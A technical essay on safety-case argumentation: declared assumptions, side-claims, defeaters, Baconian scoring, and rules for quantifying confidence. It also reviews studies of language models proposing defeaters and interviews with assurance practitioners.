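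The case for declaring assumptions is strongest when someone else can support them. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a component's developer guarantees some behaviour provided that its environment meets certain conditions. Cliff Jones, in whose honour Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper, developed an early version of this method for programs that run concurrently. Suppose a motor controller is guaranteed to stop the motor within 50 milliseconds as long as its supply stays above 20 volts. The controller's developer knows nothing about the customer's power supply, so can only assume that it meets this condition. The power supply's manufacturer guarantees at least 22 volts, and whoever connects the two can check that this is enough.

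The car industry has a formal procedure for this. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, describes a "safety element out of context", which is a part such as a microcontroller that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down the requirements and conditions of use it has assumed, and can properly leave those assumptions unsupported. The company that builds the part into a vehicle has to check that the assumptions hold there, and if they don't, it has to change the vehicle or the part.

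The reusable theories in Assurance 2.0 also come with side-claims, which anyone applying a theory must support. Some of these are preconditions that the user must satisfy before starting. For example, a theory that relies on tools for one requirements notation can't be used on requirements written in another. This implements Rushby's earlier demand that authors check a claim's assumptions wherever they use it.

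The defence fails if nobody takes over responsibility for the assumption. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, and the developers had left one calculation unprotected because the value involved could not exceed its limit on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value exceeded the limit and the navigation system shut down. The assumption had been reasonable for Ariane 4, but nobody properly checked it for Ariane 5.

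A customer also needs to see the supplier's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model that it could build on, but they say frontier AI developers do not currently supply one. Without one, the company has no list of conditions to check and has to guess what the developer's safety claims depend on.

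If the supplier provides such an argument, the customer also has to be able to trust it. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) allows a guarantee to be accepted only if the whole section of the safety case that supports it is grounded well enough to justify the decisions others will base on it.

This defence is weak for the assumption that all hazards of the control system have been identified. A customer could add hazards that arise at its own site, but the manufacturer knows the machine's wiring best. If the manufacturer doesn't support the claim that the list is complete, probably no later party can. A GSN assumption doesn't have to name the party who will check it, so a reader can't tell from the diagram whether the manufacturer has passed the question to someone else or left it open.

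### Does the side-claim have better support?

Calling "all hazards have been identified" a side-claim provides no evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author might support it by showing that a team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Hawkins and colleagues would accept much the same evidence in a confidence argument.

In Assurance 2.0's two-step treatment of evidence, "a competent team applied the method diligently" is a claim about what someone measured, and "all hazards have been identified" is a claim about what that means. The step from the first to the second is a substitution, so it should be deductive. It would therefore need a side-claim that a competent, diligent team using this method never misses a hazard, and no method has such a record. Fault tree analysis is well accepted, yet in the spacecraft comparison that Leveson describes, it missed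 causes that her own method found.

The author now has several imperfect options. They could assume that the method never fails, which is false, or flag the step as inductive. They could also claim less, for example that the team has found every hazard the method can reveal. Rushby notes that weakening the conclusion is logically equivalent to adding the missing premise. The top claim would then be that the machine is safe *unless* a hazard is missing from the list. Few manufacturers would want to publish that claim, but a regulator could see from it exactly what the argument has established.

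The objection is therefore right about support, but the side-claim improves the argument in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim about hazards to establish that the argument considers them in combination as well as individually. An author writing one for the control system would have to ask what happens if H2 and H3 occur together, which the GSN assumption left out. The side-claim also sits at the step that depends on it, so a reader doesn't have to search further down the diagram for it.

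Assurance 2.0 makes authors more likely to include the premise, because a decomposition over hazards isn't finished without it. In the factory-press example from the GSN guidance, the author pointed to a list of hazards but never claimed that it was complete. An Assurance 2.0 author who divided the argument the same way would have to write that claim or openly assume it. But a sentence that every decomposition requires can soon become routine, and an author could copy "all hazards have been identified, individually and in combination" from a template without having looked for any.

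### Safety reasoning is inductive

The working group that maintains GSN considers a deductive safety argument unattainable. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree with its reason, accepting that evidence never guarantees a claim about the world and so a safety case as a whole can't be a proof. But they want to confine this uncertainty to the premises, where people can weigh the evidence, and to make the reasoning above them deductive. Philosophers call this approach natural language deductivism. Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, because she thought the approach misrepresents how people ordinarily argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride", since a safety case is more tightly organised than an ordinary debate.

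Carl Hempel raised a harder problem for deductive reasoning in science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but not if it is encased in something rigid or if someone is hammering one end flat. Nobody can list every exception. By the same reasoning, any side-claim might omit some condition, so it would be more accurate to call every step inductive.

Rushby answers that labelling the step inductive would gain nothing, because the label doesn't identify the missing condition. It would also weaken the author's commitment, from saying that these are the conditions that matter, "and this is where we make our stand", to saying that the claim holds under these conditions but there may be others. Rushby admits that the stronger, deductive commitment is philosophically hubris, but defends it because a definite statement puts more pressure on the author's justification and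 alerts reviewers. This is a plausible prediction about reviewers, but a confident statement might also lead some of them to stop looking for missing conditions.

In practice, engineers may have to choose between a claim that guarantees the conclusion but has poor evidence and a weaker claim that has good evidence but only suggests the conclusion. Rushby considers both options unsatisfactory and says that if engineers can't write a better argument, they should change the design. This is good advice for hazard H4. Without a design change, the manufacturer has to claim that analysts have found every way the machine could start unexpectedly. If the engineers fit an interlock to the guard, they can argue instead that the interlock reliably cuts the power and that nobody can reach the moving parts while the guard is closed, and they can test both claims.

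Changing the design won't always help. No change to an insulin pump could show that its makers have thought of every hazard, and a material that causes no known allergies may still harm somebody. In such cases, an openly inductive step is better than a false side-claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a step of this kind in an argument that criminals will not be able to misuse an AI model for cyberattacks. The evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous system, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real-world conditions. The step is still inductive, because a procedure that worked in one realistic test may fail in a real emergency. But stating the side-claim lets a reviewer ask which conditions the test left out, such as an emergency at night, with senior staff away and customers demanding that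 the service stay online.

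## Searching for reasons the argument may be wrong

An author can write a side-claim without testing it, so some researchers think a premise should be trusted because it has survived serious attempts to refute it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 dismissed conclusions based only on a list of positive instances. As Graydon (2016) recounts in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Bacon thought that support for a generalisation grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it has held, and that one counterexample refutes it. By this standard, ten thousand uneventful starts are weak support for a machine's safety if every one followed a normal shutdown, and a single start after a power cut would be more informative.

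### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may be wrong. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes three kinds and illustrates them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

| Kind | What it attacks | Tweety | Control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | The machine restarts while someone is reaching into it (H4) |
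| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat | The fault tree describes a valve that a contractor has since replaced |
| Undercutting | The step between them | Tweety is too young to fly | The hazard list may be incomplete |

How the author should respond depends on the kind of defeater. A rebutting defeater usually means changing the system or the claim, an undermining one calls for better evidence, and an undercutting one calls for another premise. A doubt can also change from one kind to another. Before anyone finds H4, an engineer can only object that the list may be incomplete, but once someone finds it, H4 rebuts the claim that the machine is safe.

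### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, an author supports a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and then eliminating them. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a keypad for entering settings into a medical device. In their GSN diagram, the claim is that the developers have mitigated entry errors caused by the keypad's design. A context element lists three such errors: ambiguous markings, pressing several keys at once, and "bounce", where one press registers twice. Each error has its own goal, but the diagram includes no statement that the list is complete.

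Goodenough and colleagues then redraw the argument as follows:

1. They write the three errors as rebutting defeaters.
2. They write out the rule that the GSN diagram left implicit: if the developers have mitigated all *identified* design errors, they have mitigated entry errors caused by the design.
3. They ask when this rule would fail, which gives them an undercutting defeater: the developers may not have identified all the relevant design errors.

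An author who follows this procedure has to write down the premise hidden in the context element. Goodenough and colleagues do not work out what would eliminate that defeater. They instead develop the claim that the markings are unambiguous, citing as evidence that experts found no ambiguities in the design and that logs of people using the keypad show no errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design or followed a poor process. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical. Goodenough and colleagues treat the first four doubts as eliminated but leave open whether the users and the conditions were typical.

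Goodenough and colleagues eliminate the doubt about the review process by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practice, which they treat as too obvious to need support. A GSN author would probably have marked this claim as an assumption. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can go on raising doubts forever, and stop when they find no further doubt credible. So their arguments also end in unsupported premises, but only after someone has questioned the steps above those premises.

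### What a count of defeaters leaves out

Goodenough and colleagues write the result for the keypad markings as 4|6, read "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability. A score of 0|n means no confidence in the claim, and n|n means total confidence. They stress that the score is not a fraction and has little to do with the probability that the claim is true.

Suppose an engineer lists ten defeaters for the control-system argument and eliminates nine, for a score of 9|10. If H4 was not on the list, the score is the same whether or not the machine has that hazard. If there are ten more valid defeaters that nobody listed, the engineer has eliminated 9 out of 20, or 45% rather than 90%, but the score is still 9|10.

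A more careful search can also produce a lower score. An engineer who lists three easy doubts and eliminates them all scores 3|3, or total confidence, while one who lists twenty and eliminates eighteen scores 18|20. Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They consider the second number less interesting and want readers to look at the doubts that remain. Knowing that the keypad's test users may have been untypical is more useful than knowing the score. But the engineer who scored 3|3 has no listed doubts left for readers to examine.

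Graydon objects that the count is not what "Baconian probability" originally meant. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised the idea, assumed that each field of research has an established list of the variables that can falsify its generalisations, with the most important first. Researchers run a series of tests, each varying one more item on the list along with all the earlier ones. For example, when Karl von Frisch put sugar on blue card to test whether bees could recognise the colour, he also varied features such as shape and smell in case the bees were relying on those. In Cohen's scheme, 4|6 means that a hypothesis passed the fourth of six tests, and therefore the first three. It has better support than a hypothesis that passed only the first three, but the scores do not show how much better.

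Defeaters have no such order, so a score of 9|10 could leave open a trivial doubt about a label or the doubt that the hazard list is incomplete. Cohen considered counting the tests a hypothesis passed but rejected the idea, partly because some variables matter much more than others. The total in his scheme also came from the experience of a whole field, while the total in a safety case is the number of defeaters one team thought of. Graydon recommends giving the new measure a different name and warning regulators and developers that its validity still needs careful study.

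### Keeping defeaters on record

In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a defeater, even a vague one, to any part of the argument. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe the procedure, the claim under suspicion then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top. A single doubt can therefore keep the whole case open. Someone investigates the doubt in a subcase attached to the defeater, with one of three results:

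- The subcase refutes the defeater, and the original argument stands.
- The subcase confirms the defeater, and the developers change the argument, and perhaps the system, until the defeater no longer applies.
- The developers accept the defeater as a residual doubt, and justify this by its likelihood and the harm it could do.

Refuted defeaters can stay in the file as commentary, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developers answered it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The argument includes a side-claim that these are the only things to consider. One defeater is that each of them may work today but fail soon. Investigating it shows that the claim should also have covered whether the light will keep working, so the authors expand the argument.

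Under these rules, a claim with no support counts as unsupported, but if the author marks it as an assumption, it counts as true until someone attaches a defeater. An author who has no support for "all hazards have been identified" can therefore make it count as true by relabelling it as an assumption. Reviewers are supposed to check assumptions, but it is up to them to raise the challenge.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, but they also allow an author to start from "the system is unsafe" and refute every reason why it might be. They warn of a logical fallacy in arguments of this type. Suppose that any of the reasons d₁ to dₙ would make the system unsafe:

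d₁ or d₂ or … or dₙ implies unsafe

Refuting all of these reasons does not show that the system is safe, because something else could make it unsafe. The author also needs the converse:

unsafe implies d₁ or d₂ or … or dₙ

This second statement is "all hazards have been identified" in another form, so an author who argues negatively still depends on that premise.

The current GSN standard has an optional "dialectic extension" for challenges. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a reviewer draws an arrow to the element or link being challenged. The reviewer could, for example, dispute the link between a goal and a hazard list without disputing the list itself. A large X marks a goal or link that the challenge has refuted. Under the standard, experts judge how much of the rest of the argument is affected, and the author will probably need to redraw it. The author also decides whether to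 keep the challenge in the final diagram, so a regulator may receive a diagram with no record of it.

### Attacking the hazard list

Evidence of the same type tends to have the same weaknesses, so authors can start their search with the known ones. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists four defeaters for static analysis, in which a tool looks for errors in code without running it. The tool may miss some errors, the engineers may have misused it, a human reviewer may have overlooked a real error, and some of the code may not have been analysed. Even a perfect analysis leaves an undercutting defeater, because static analysis cannot detect certain kinds of error, such as mistakes in the requirements.

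Similar doubts apply to a hazard analysis. Suppose the evidence for "All hazards have been identified" is the report from a workshop on the control system.

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The team applied its method badly | Undermining | An outsider repeats part of the analysis and gets the same result |
| The team dismissed a real hazard as not credible | Undermining | Maintenance staff review the rejected hazards and the reasons |
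| The team left out part of the machine or its use | Undermining | An engineer checks the report against the wiring diagram and the maintenance schedule |
| The installed machine differs from the one the team analysed | Undermining | Inspectors compare the two after installation and after each change |
| The method cannot reveal hazards in which every component works | Undercutting | A second team uses a different method and finds nothing new |
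| A similar machine has injured someone in a way that is not on the list | Rebutting | An analyst matches every known accident to an entry |
| There is a hazard nobody has thought of | Undercutting | No evidence can fully answer it |

None of these defeaters mentions the relay behind H4, but investigating several of them would lead someone to look in the right place. For example, an engineer comparing the report with the wiring diagram might ask what the relay does when power returns.

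The last defeater is too general to guide a search. Viger's talk *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025) contrasts a similar doubt, that there might be "an unconsidered factor somewhere", with one that specifies a fault and the claim it threatens. The general doubt is reasonable for a hazard list, but the developers can only accept it as a residual doubt, and they then have to show that it is tolerable. By the earlier calculation, the probability that the list omits a hazard as frequent as H4 would have to be below 1%, and answering the other six defeaters would not establish that. Fitting an interlock to the guard would make the residual doubt much easier to accept.

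### Defeaters proposed by language models

Engineers using eliminative argumentation may still miss relevant defeaters, so *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed having AI models suggest some. Gohar and colleagues presented one such process, CoDefeater, in 2024. In initial trials on two systems, language models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes this success as preliminary.

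*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had generated for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. One was that the CERN argument relied totally on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss and assumed that its warnings would always come in time, which is the kind of unsupported premise that critics of safety cases have in mind.

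The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, about 43 of 171, as reasonable doubts or errors, so an engineer would read roughly four to find one worth pursuing. Viger reports in his talk that about 52% gave concrete information on all three points and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the system on assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the people and about 30% only from the model, so each missed many that the other found. These figures do not include defeaters that both missed.

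Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless when it searches for defeaters, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than unjustified confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but an engineer who has rejected a hundred poor suggestions may reject a good one out of fatigue, and a regulator may trust an argument too much because a model has "checked" it.

It is also hard to say which suggestions are good. Rohlinger and colleagues examined how two reviewers had scored the same defeaters from 0 to 2 on each of the three points. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed rate of agreement, pₒ, for the rate expected by chance, pₑ:

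κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the explanations of why something was wrong in the cruise-control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.44, on the question of where the problem lay in the same case.

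Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier on defeaters that two reviewers had mostly agreed about, then tested it mainly on ones they had disputed. Its reported average score of 0.84 (where 1 is perfect) is for a general match with the two reviewers. Against one reviewer at a time, the same model scored between 0.43 and 0.69. They also report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but this comparison uses defeaters selected because the reviewers disagreed, so it understates the reviewers' agreement. The classifier gave the top mark in 169 of its 184 ratings for "what" and "why", so an engineer who used it to filter out poor suggestions would still have to read nearly all of them.

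GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may produce fewer poor suggestions. A better model would still need the right information. If it is given only the control-system diagram, it can point out that the hazard list may be incomplete, but it cannot identify a relay that appears only in the wiring diagram. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon made a related point in 2025. He found that researchers had begun to count hazards and failure conditions as defeaters, although these differ from flaws in reasoning, and suggested that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

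### Who should do the search

Authors have good reasons not to search hard for flaws in their own arguments, since every defeater they raise means more work and may delay approval. BlackBerry QNX, which used eliminative induction when it certified its operating system in 2018, acknowledges that exposing weaknesses may not suit a company trying to get an inadequate product certified. An author under pressure could list ten doubts that already have good answers and present the list as a thorough search.

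An outside reviewer does not have this incentive and may have different blind spots. A second search also makes it possible to estimate how many valid defeaters both searches missed, which cannot be estimated from a score of 9|10. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. Suppose the developer finds 10 valid defeaters, a reviewer working separately finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The reviewer found 4 of the developer's 10, which suggests that the reviewer finds about 40% of all valid defeaters. If 8 is 40%, the total is about 20. The two lists contain 14 different defeaters, so about 6 are still missing.

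The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. People with similar training tend to find the same obvious ones, so the true number missing is probably higher than the estimate. The reviewer must also search before seeing the developer's list. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether assessors should see the developers' defeaters at all. They quote their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument "is a brief, not a debate". Their software can hide or show defeaters, so an assessor could search with them hidden and then compare the two sets.

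An independent reviewer who has only the diagram has the same problem as the language model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors may commission independent analyses by different methods, though they do not expect assessors to repeat the developers' work. For the control system, this could mean a second hazard analysis by people with access to the machine. That would take far more work than reading the argument, but it would have a realistic chance of finding H4.

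A language model's search is not independent if the author runs it, even though the model has no stake in the approval. The author writes the prompt and decides which suggestions to keep, as the eight practitioners did. An assessor could run the model instead, or ask for its complete output and the developers' reason for each rejection.

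## Evidence on whether these methods expose weak premises

Critics and defenders of safety cases disagree about whether putting a number on confidence reveals weak premises, and about whether reviewers who use any of the proposed methods find more flaws than reviewers who only read the argument. Evidence could settle both questions. Researchers have published a good deal of mathematics on confidence but very few measurements of either effect.

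### Two simple rules

Assurance 2.0 measures confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Its developers originally combined these probabilities by two simple rules. Suppose a step has five subclaims, all of which must be true, and an assessor has 0.95 confidence in each.

- Multiplication: if the subclaims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.
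- Adding doubts: each subclaim leaves a doubt of 0.05. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, 0.25, so confidence is at least 0.75 however the subclaims depend on one another.

Both rules make a weak premise obvious. If confidence in one of the five premises falls to 0.5, multiplying the confidences gives 0.41 and adding the doubts gives at least 0.30.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a December 2025 technical report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that the results shrink at every level, so confidence in the top claim is always very low, and that the results hardly depend on how the argument is built. If each of the five subclaims rests on five more, each with a confidence of 0.95, confidence in the top claim is 0.28 by multiplication and zero by adding doubts.

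A low result can be correct. If a conclusion needs 25 independent premises, each with a one in twenty chance of being false, the probability that they all hold is 0.28. Their other reason, that subclaims can support a claim in different ways, is better. For example, a second, independent analysis of the same code should raise confidence that the code is sound, but multiplying the subclaims' probabilities lowers it.

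### A different rule for each kind of step

The new method has several rules, and the assessor chooses one based on how the subclaims support the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby apply each rule to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
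| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 0.9 by the later confidences given the earlier claims (0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Take an average weighted by importance (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

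The same three subclaims can therefore yield a figure anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule used. An author who wants a high figure has an incentive to describe the evidence as diverse, so a reviewer needs to check the choice of rule as carefully as the inputs.

For evidence, the rule follows the two-step treatment in Assurance 2.0, which separates what someone measured from what the measurement means:

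confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the side-claim

The earlier example moves from test coverage to the claim that the code has no unreachable parts. Its side-claim is that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program, not the source code. If an assessor puts the first factor at 0.95 and the second at 0.9, confidence in the useful claim is about 0.86. If the testers used the source code, the second factor and the resulting confidence are both zero.

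Confidence in a side-claim multiplies the result of every other kind of step too, so how much a premise affects the overall confidence depends on where the author puts it. In Graydon's reworked insulin-pump argument, the claim that the hazard log is complete is an ordinary goal beside five goals about individual hazards. Suppose an assessor has 0.95 confidence in each of those five but only 0.1 confidence that the log is complete. An equal average of all six is 0.81. If the completeness of the log is a side-claim instead, the result is 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.1.

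Two of the new rules have problems of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby use the weighted average for arguments over hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 in the three corresponding subclaims give an average of 0.905. But the system is safe only if all three subclaims are true, and the probability of that cannot exceed 0.80, the confidence in the least certain one. The average is closer to the chance that the system copes with whichever problem arises next, which a regulator might also want to know.

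The other problem concerns diverse evidence. They start with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, then multiply the 5% and 10% doubts to get 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They multiply this by their 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are sufficiently independent, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding good evidence has reduced confidence. The calculation wrongly treats a failure of independence as if it destroyed all the evidence. In the worst case, the static analysis adds nothing and the developers still have the evidence from testing.

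### Counterexamples to published techniques

In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques that other researchers had published. Five use Bayesian networks, which diagram how probabilities depend on one another. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one uses weighted averages. The proposers usually supported a technique with a single example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced those examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

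They found implausible answers for nine of the twelve techniques. They left out the other three because two had no example they could reproduce and the third had an example that did not suit the exercise, so the omission is not an endorsement. For six techniques, good evidence about some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others.

In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway took a system with 21 hazards and changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very poor, lowering its sufficiency score from 0.80 to 0.05. The top claim's score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged nineteen of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the top claim's score fell to 0.08. So an analyst could make the same bad evidence lower the top score slightly or drastically by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

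Another technique fails to reflect doubt about the premise that matters most in the control-system example. In the original calculation, an assessor has 85% confidence that the hazard list is complete, and the resulting confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. By this calculation, an assessor who was almost certain that hazards were missing would still be fairly confident that the system was safe.

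A third technique scores the trustworthiness of a hazard log from four questions, such as whether someone independent verified the log and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined a log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another. Documents record the engineers' independence, workshop attendance and long history of incompetence. All four questions therefore get favourable answers, and the calculated trust in the log is very high.

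Two of the twelve techniques had some evidence from people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments, and compared the answers with their formulas. The formulas typically differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 categories on a five-point scale, about as much as a student's answers differed when judging the same step twice. But they also used these answers to set the formulas' parameters. The experiment measured how well the formulas imitate students, and could not show whether the students had noticed the weak steps. Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation of their technique. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but the survey collected opinions and did not test the technique.

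### The reply: check the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the counterexamples do not affect their method because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. If one subclaim out of twenty were very doubtful, reviewers would not have accepted the argument, and the average would not be calculated. For the hazard list, they multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument. If confidence in the rest is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list yields 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% yields 89.9%. At Graydon and Holloway's 0.1%, the same rule would give 0.09%, which is far more plausible than 86%.

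The reply works for the hazard list, but if reviewers must find the seriously weak premises before anyone calculates, then the review exposes those premises, not the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only that the number identifies premises that reviewers accepted with less certainty than the rest. An average is poor at this too. They acknowledge that multiplication and adding doubts are both more sensitive to a single weak subclaim, and suggest keeping both as supplementary checks.

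Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to Graydon and Holloway's criticism that dividing a hazard can raise the average confidence. The equally weighted average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but dividing the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, raises it to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this division contrived, because hazards divide naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change. Their own method also allows a simpler answer. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace, the average remains 72.5%. This works only if assessors weight hazards by risk, and Graydon and Holloway found that every published example with weights for hazards used equal ones.

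Of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, one about software testing comes closest to showing that a number can expose an unsupported premise. A developer argues that software is correct because it passed its tests, and assumes without evidence that the test oracle is correct. Averaging confidences of 97%, 99% and, for the oracle, 92% gives 96%, which would hardly alert a reader to the unsupported assumption. They then build a Bayesian network by hand to estimate how often an incorrect system would pass the tests. They report 33%, falling to 13% if the developer first establishes that the specification is testable.

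Those percentages do not follow from the inputs they print, under which an incorrect system passes at most 30% of the time. Recalculating from those inputs gives about 14% and 8%. The improvement is still in the same direction, and they admit that they "plucked" the inputs "from the air". The network showed that the oracle deserved attention, but only because they had already given the oracle a chance of being wrong. If an assessor had entered complete confidence in it, the calculation would not have corrected the mistake. An analyst who never thought of hazard H4 would likewise enter a high figure for the hazard list.

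A calculation is more useful for deciding which known doubts deserve work. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R, where P is the probability that the argument is correct:

R = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

With the earlier figures for the control system (0.001 a year, or 0.1 if a hazard like H4 is missing), a 1% chance of an omission makes R about 0.002. About half of that comes from the possible omission, even though a 1% chance sounds negligible. At a 10% chance, the possible omission accounts for more than nine-tenths of R, and further testing of the listed hazards would waste money.

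### Assumptions in subjective logic

A recent proposal gives declared assumptions a direct effect on the calculated result. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which replaces a single probability with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. Given r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, they are usually:

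belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a company checks eight of its old hazard lists and finds that six were complete and two were not. In subjective logic, its opinion that the next list is complete would be 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. With no record, the uncertainty would be 1. An ordinary probability of 0.5 could represent either complete ignorance or a long record of equal successes and failures, but subjective logic represents them differently.

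Herd and colleagues treat a goal with an attached assumption as conditional, so that "the system is safe" becomes "the system is safe if A is true". An author can carry this condition up to the top claim, where readers will see it, or remove it by combining the opinion about the goal with an opinion about A. The formula for the combination resembles the ordinary rule:

P(goal) = P(A) × P(goal | A) + P(not A) × P(goal | not A)

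This improves on the oval marked A in GSN, since the author must either leave the condition visible or commit to an opinion about it. Their one worked example starts with moderately good evidence and yields 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty in the top goal. They then lower the opinion about the assumption in stages, and confidence in the goal falls with it. They mislabel the most pessimistic stage "full uncertainty", although its numbers represent total disbelief, which the method is designed to distinguish from uncertainty.

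The calculation still has some older problems. In Herd and colleagues' small example, belief in the top goal is only 0.86 even when all the evidence is certain, because each step lowers it slightly. An author can also still enter complete belief in the assumption, and the assumption then has no effect on the result. Herd and colleagues chose all the inputs themselves and did not try the method with reviewers. They also say that its operators for combining claims and evidence assume independent sources, which real arguments often lack, for instance when several measurements come from the same data.

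### What reviewers and practitioners report

None of this mathematics shows whether people find more flaws. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, 2006) provides the most direct evidence that flaws survive in finished safety arguments. It reports fallacies in all three of the real safety arguments it examined. Its taxonomy includes the fallacy of composition, which is inferring that a system is safe because each part is, and the argument from ignorance, which is treating a lack of reports as proof that nothing went wrong.

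The sample is tiny, and the readers were researchers looking for fallacies. Their study identifies a real problem for supporters of stricter methods to solve, but it did not compare notations or review methods, so it cannot show which of them would have removed the flaws.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine industry practitioners, out of 45 people invited, who had between six and 25 years in the field. Three of them said that writing an assurance case makes a team think more rigorously. One, a safety analyst, described an author realising: "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Supporters of assurance cases hope for this effect. Other participants worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit safety problems because they write their own arguments.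 Leveson makes a similar complaint. Interviews with nine volunteers can show that both experiences occur, but not which is more common.

For a larger study, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners from the researchers' professional networks. The interviewees had worked on assurance for 16 years on average.

| Method | Participants who had used it |
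|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Calculated confidence on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of calculated confidence, and only one had a clearly positive opinion. Several doubted that the results were trustworthy, and some thought a baseless number was worse than no number. Others objected to the amount of work required. Diemert and colleagues note that one Bayesian technique needs two inputs for each element of the argument, so a case with about 500 elements would need about 1,000 inputs. But most of the critics had never used such a method on a real system, so their opinions show why companies avoid these methods, not whether the methods work.

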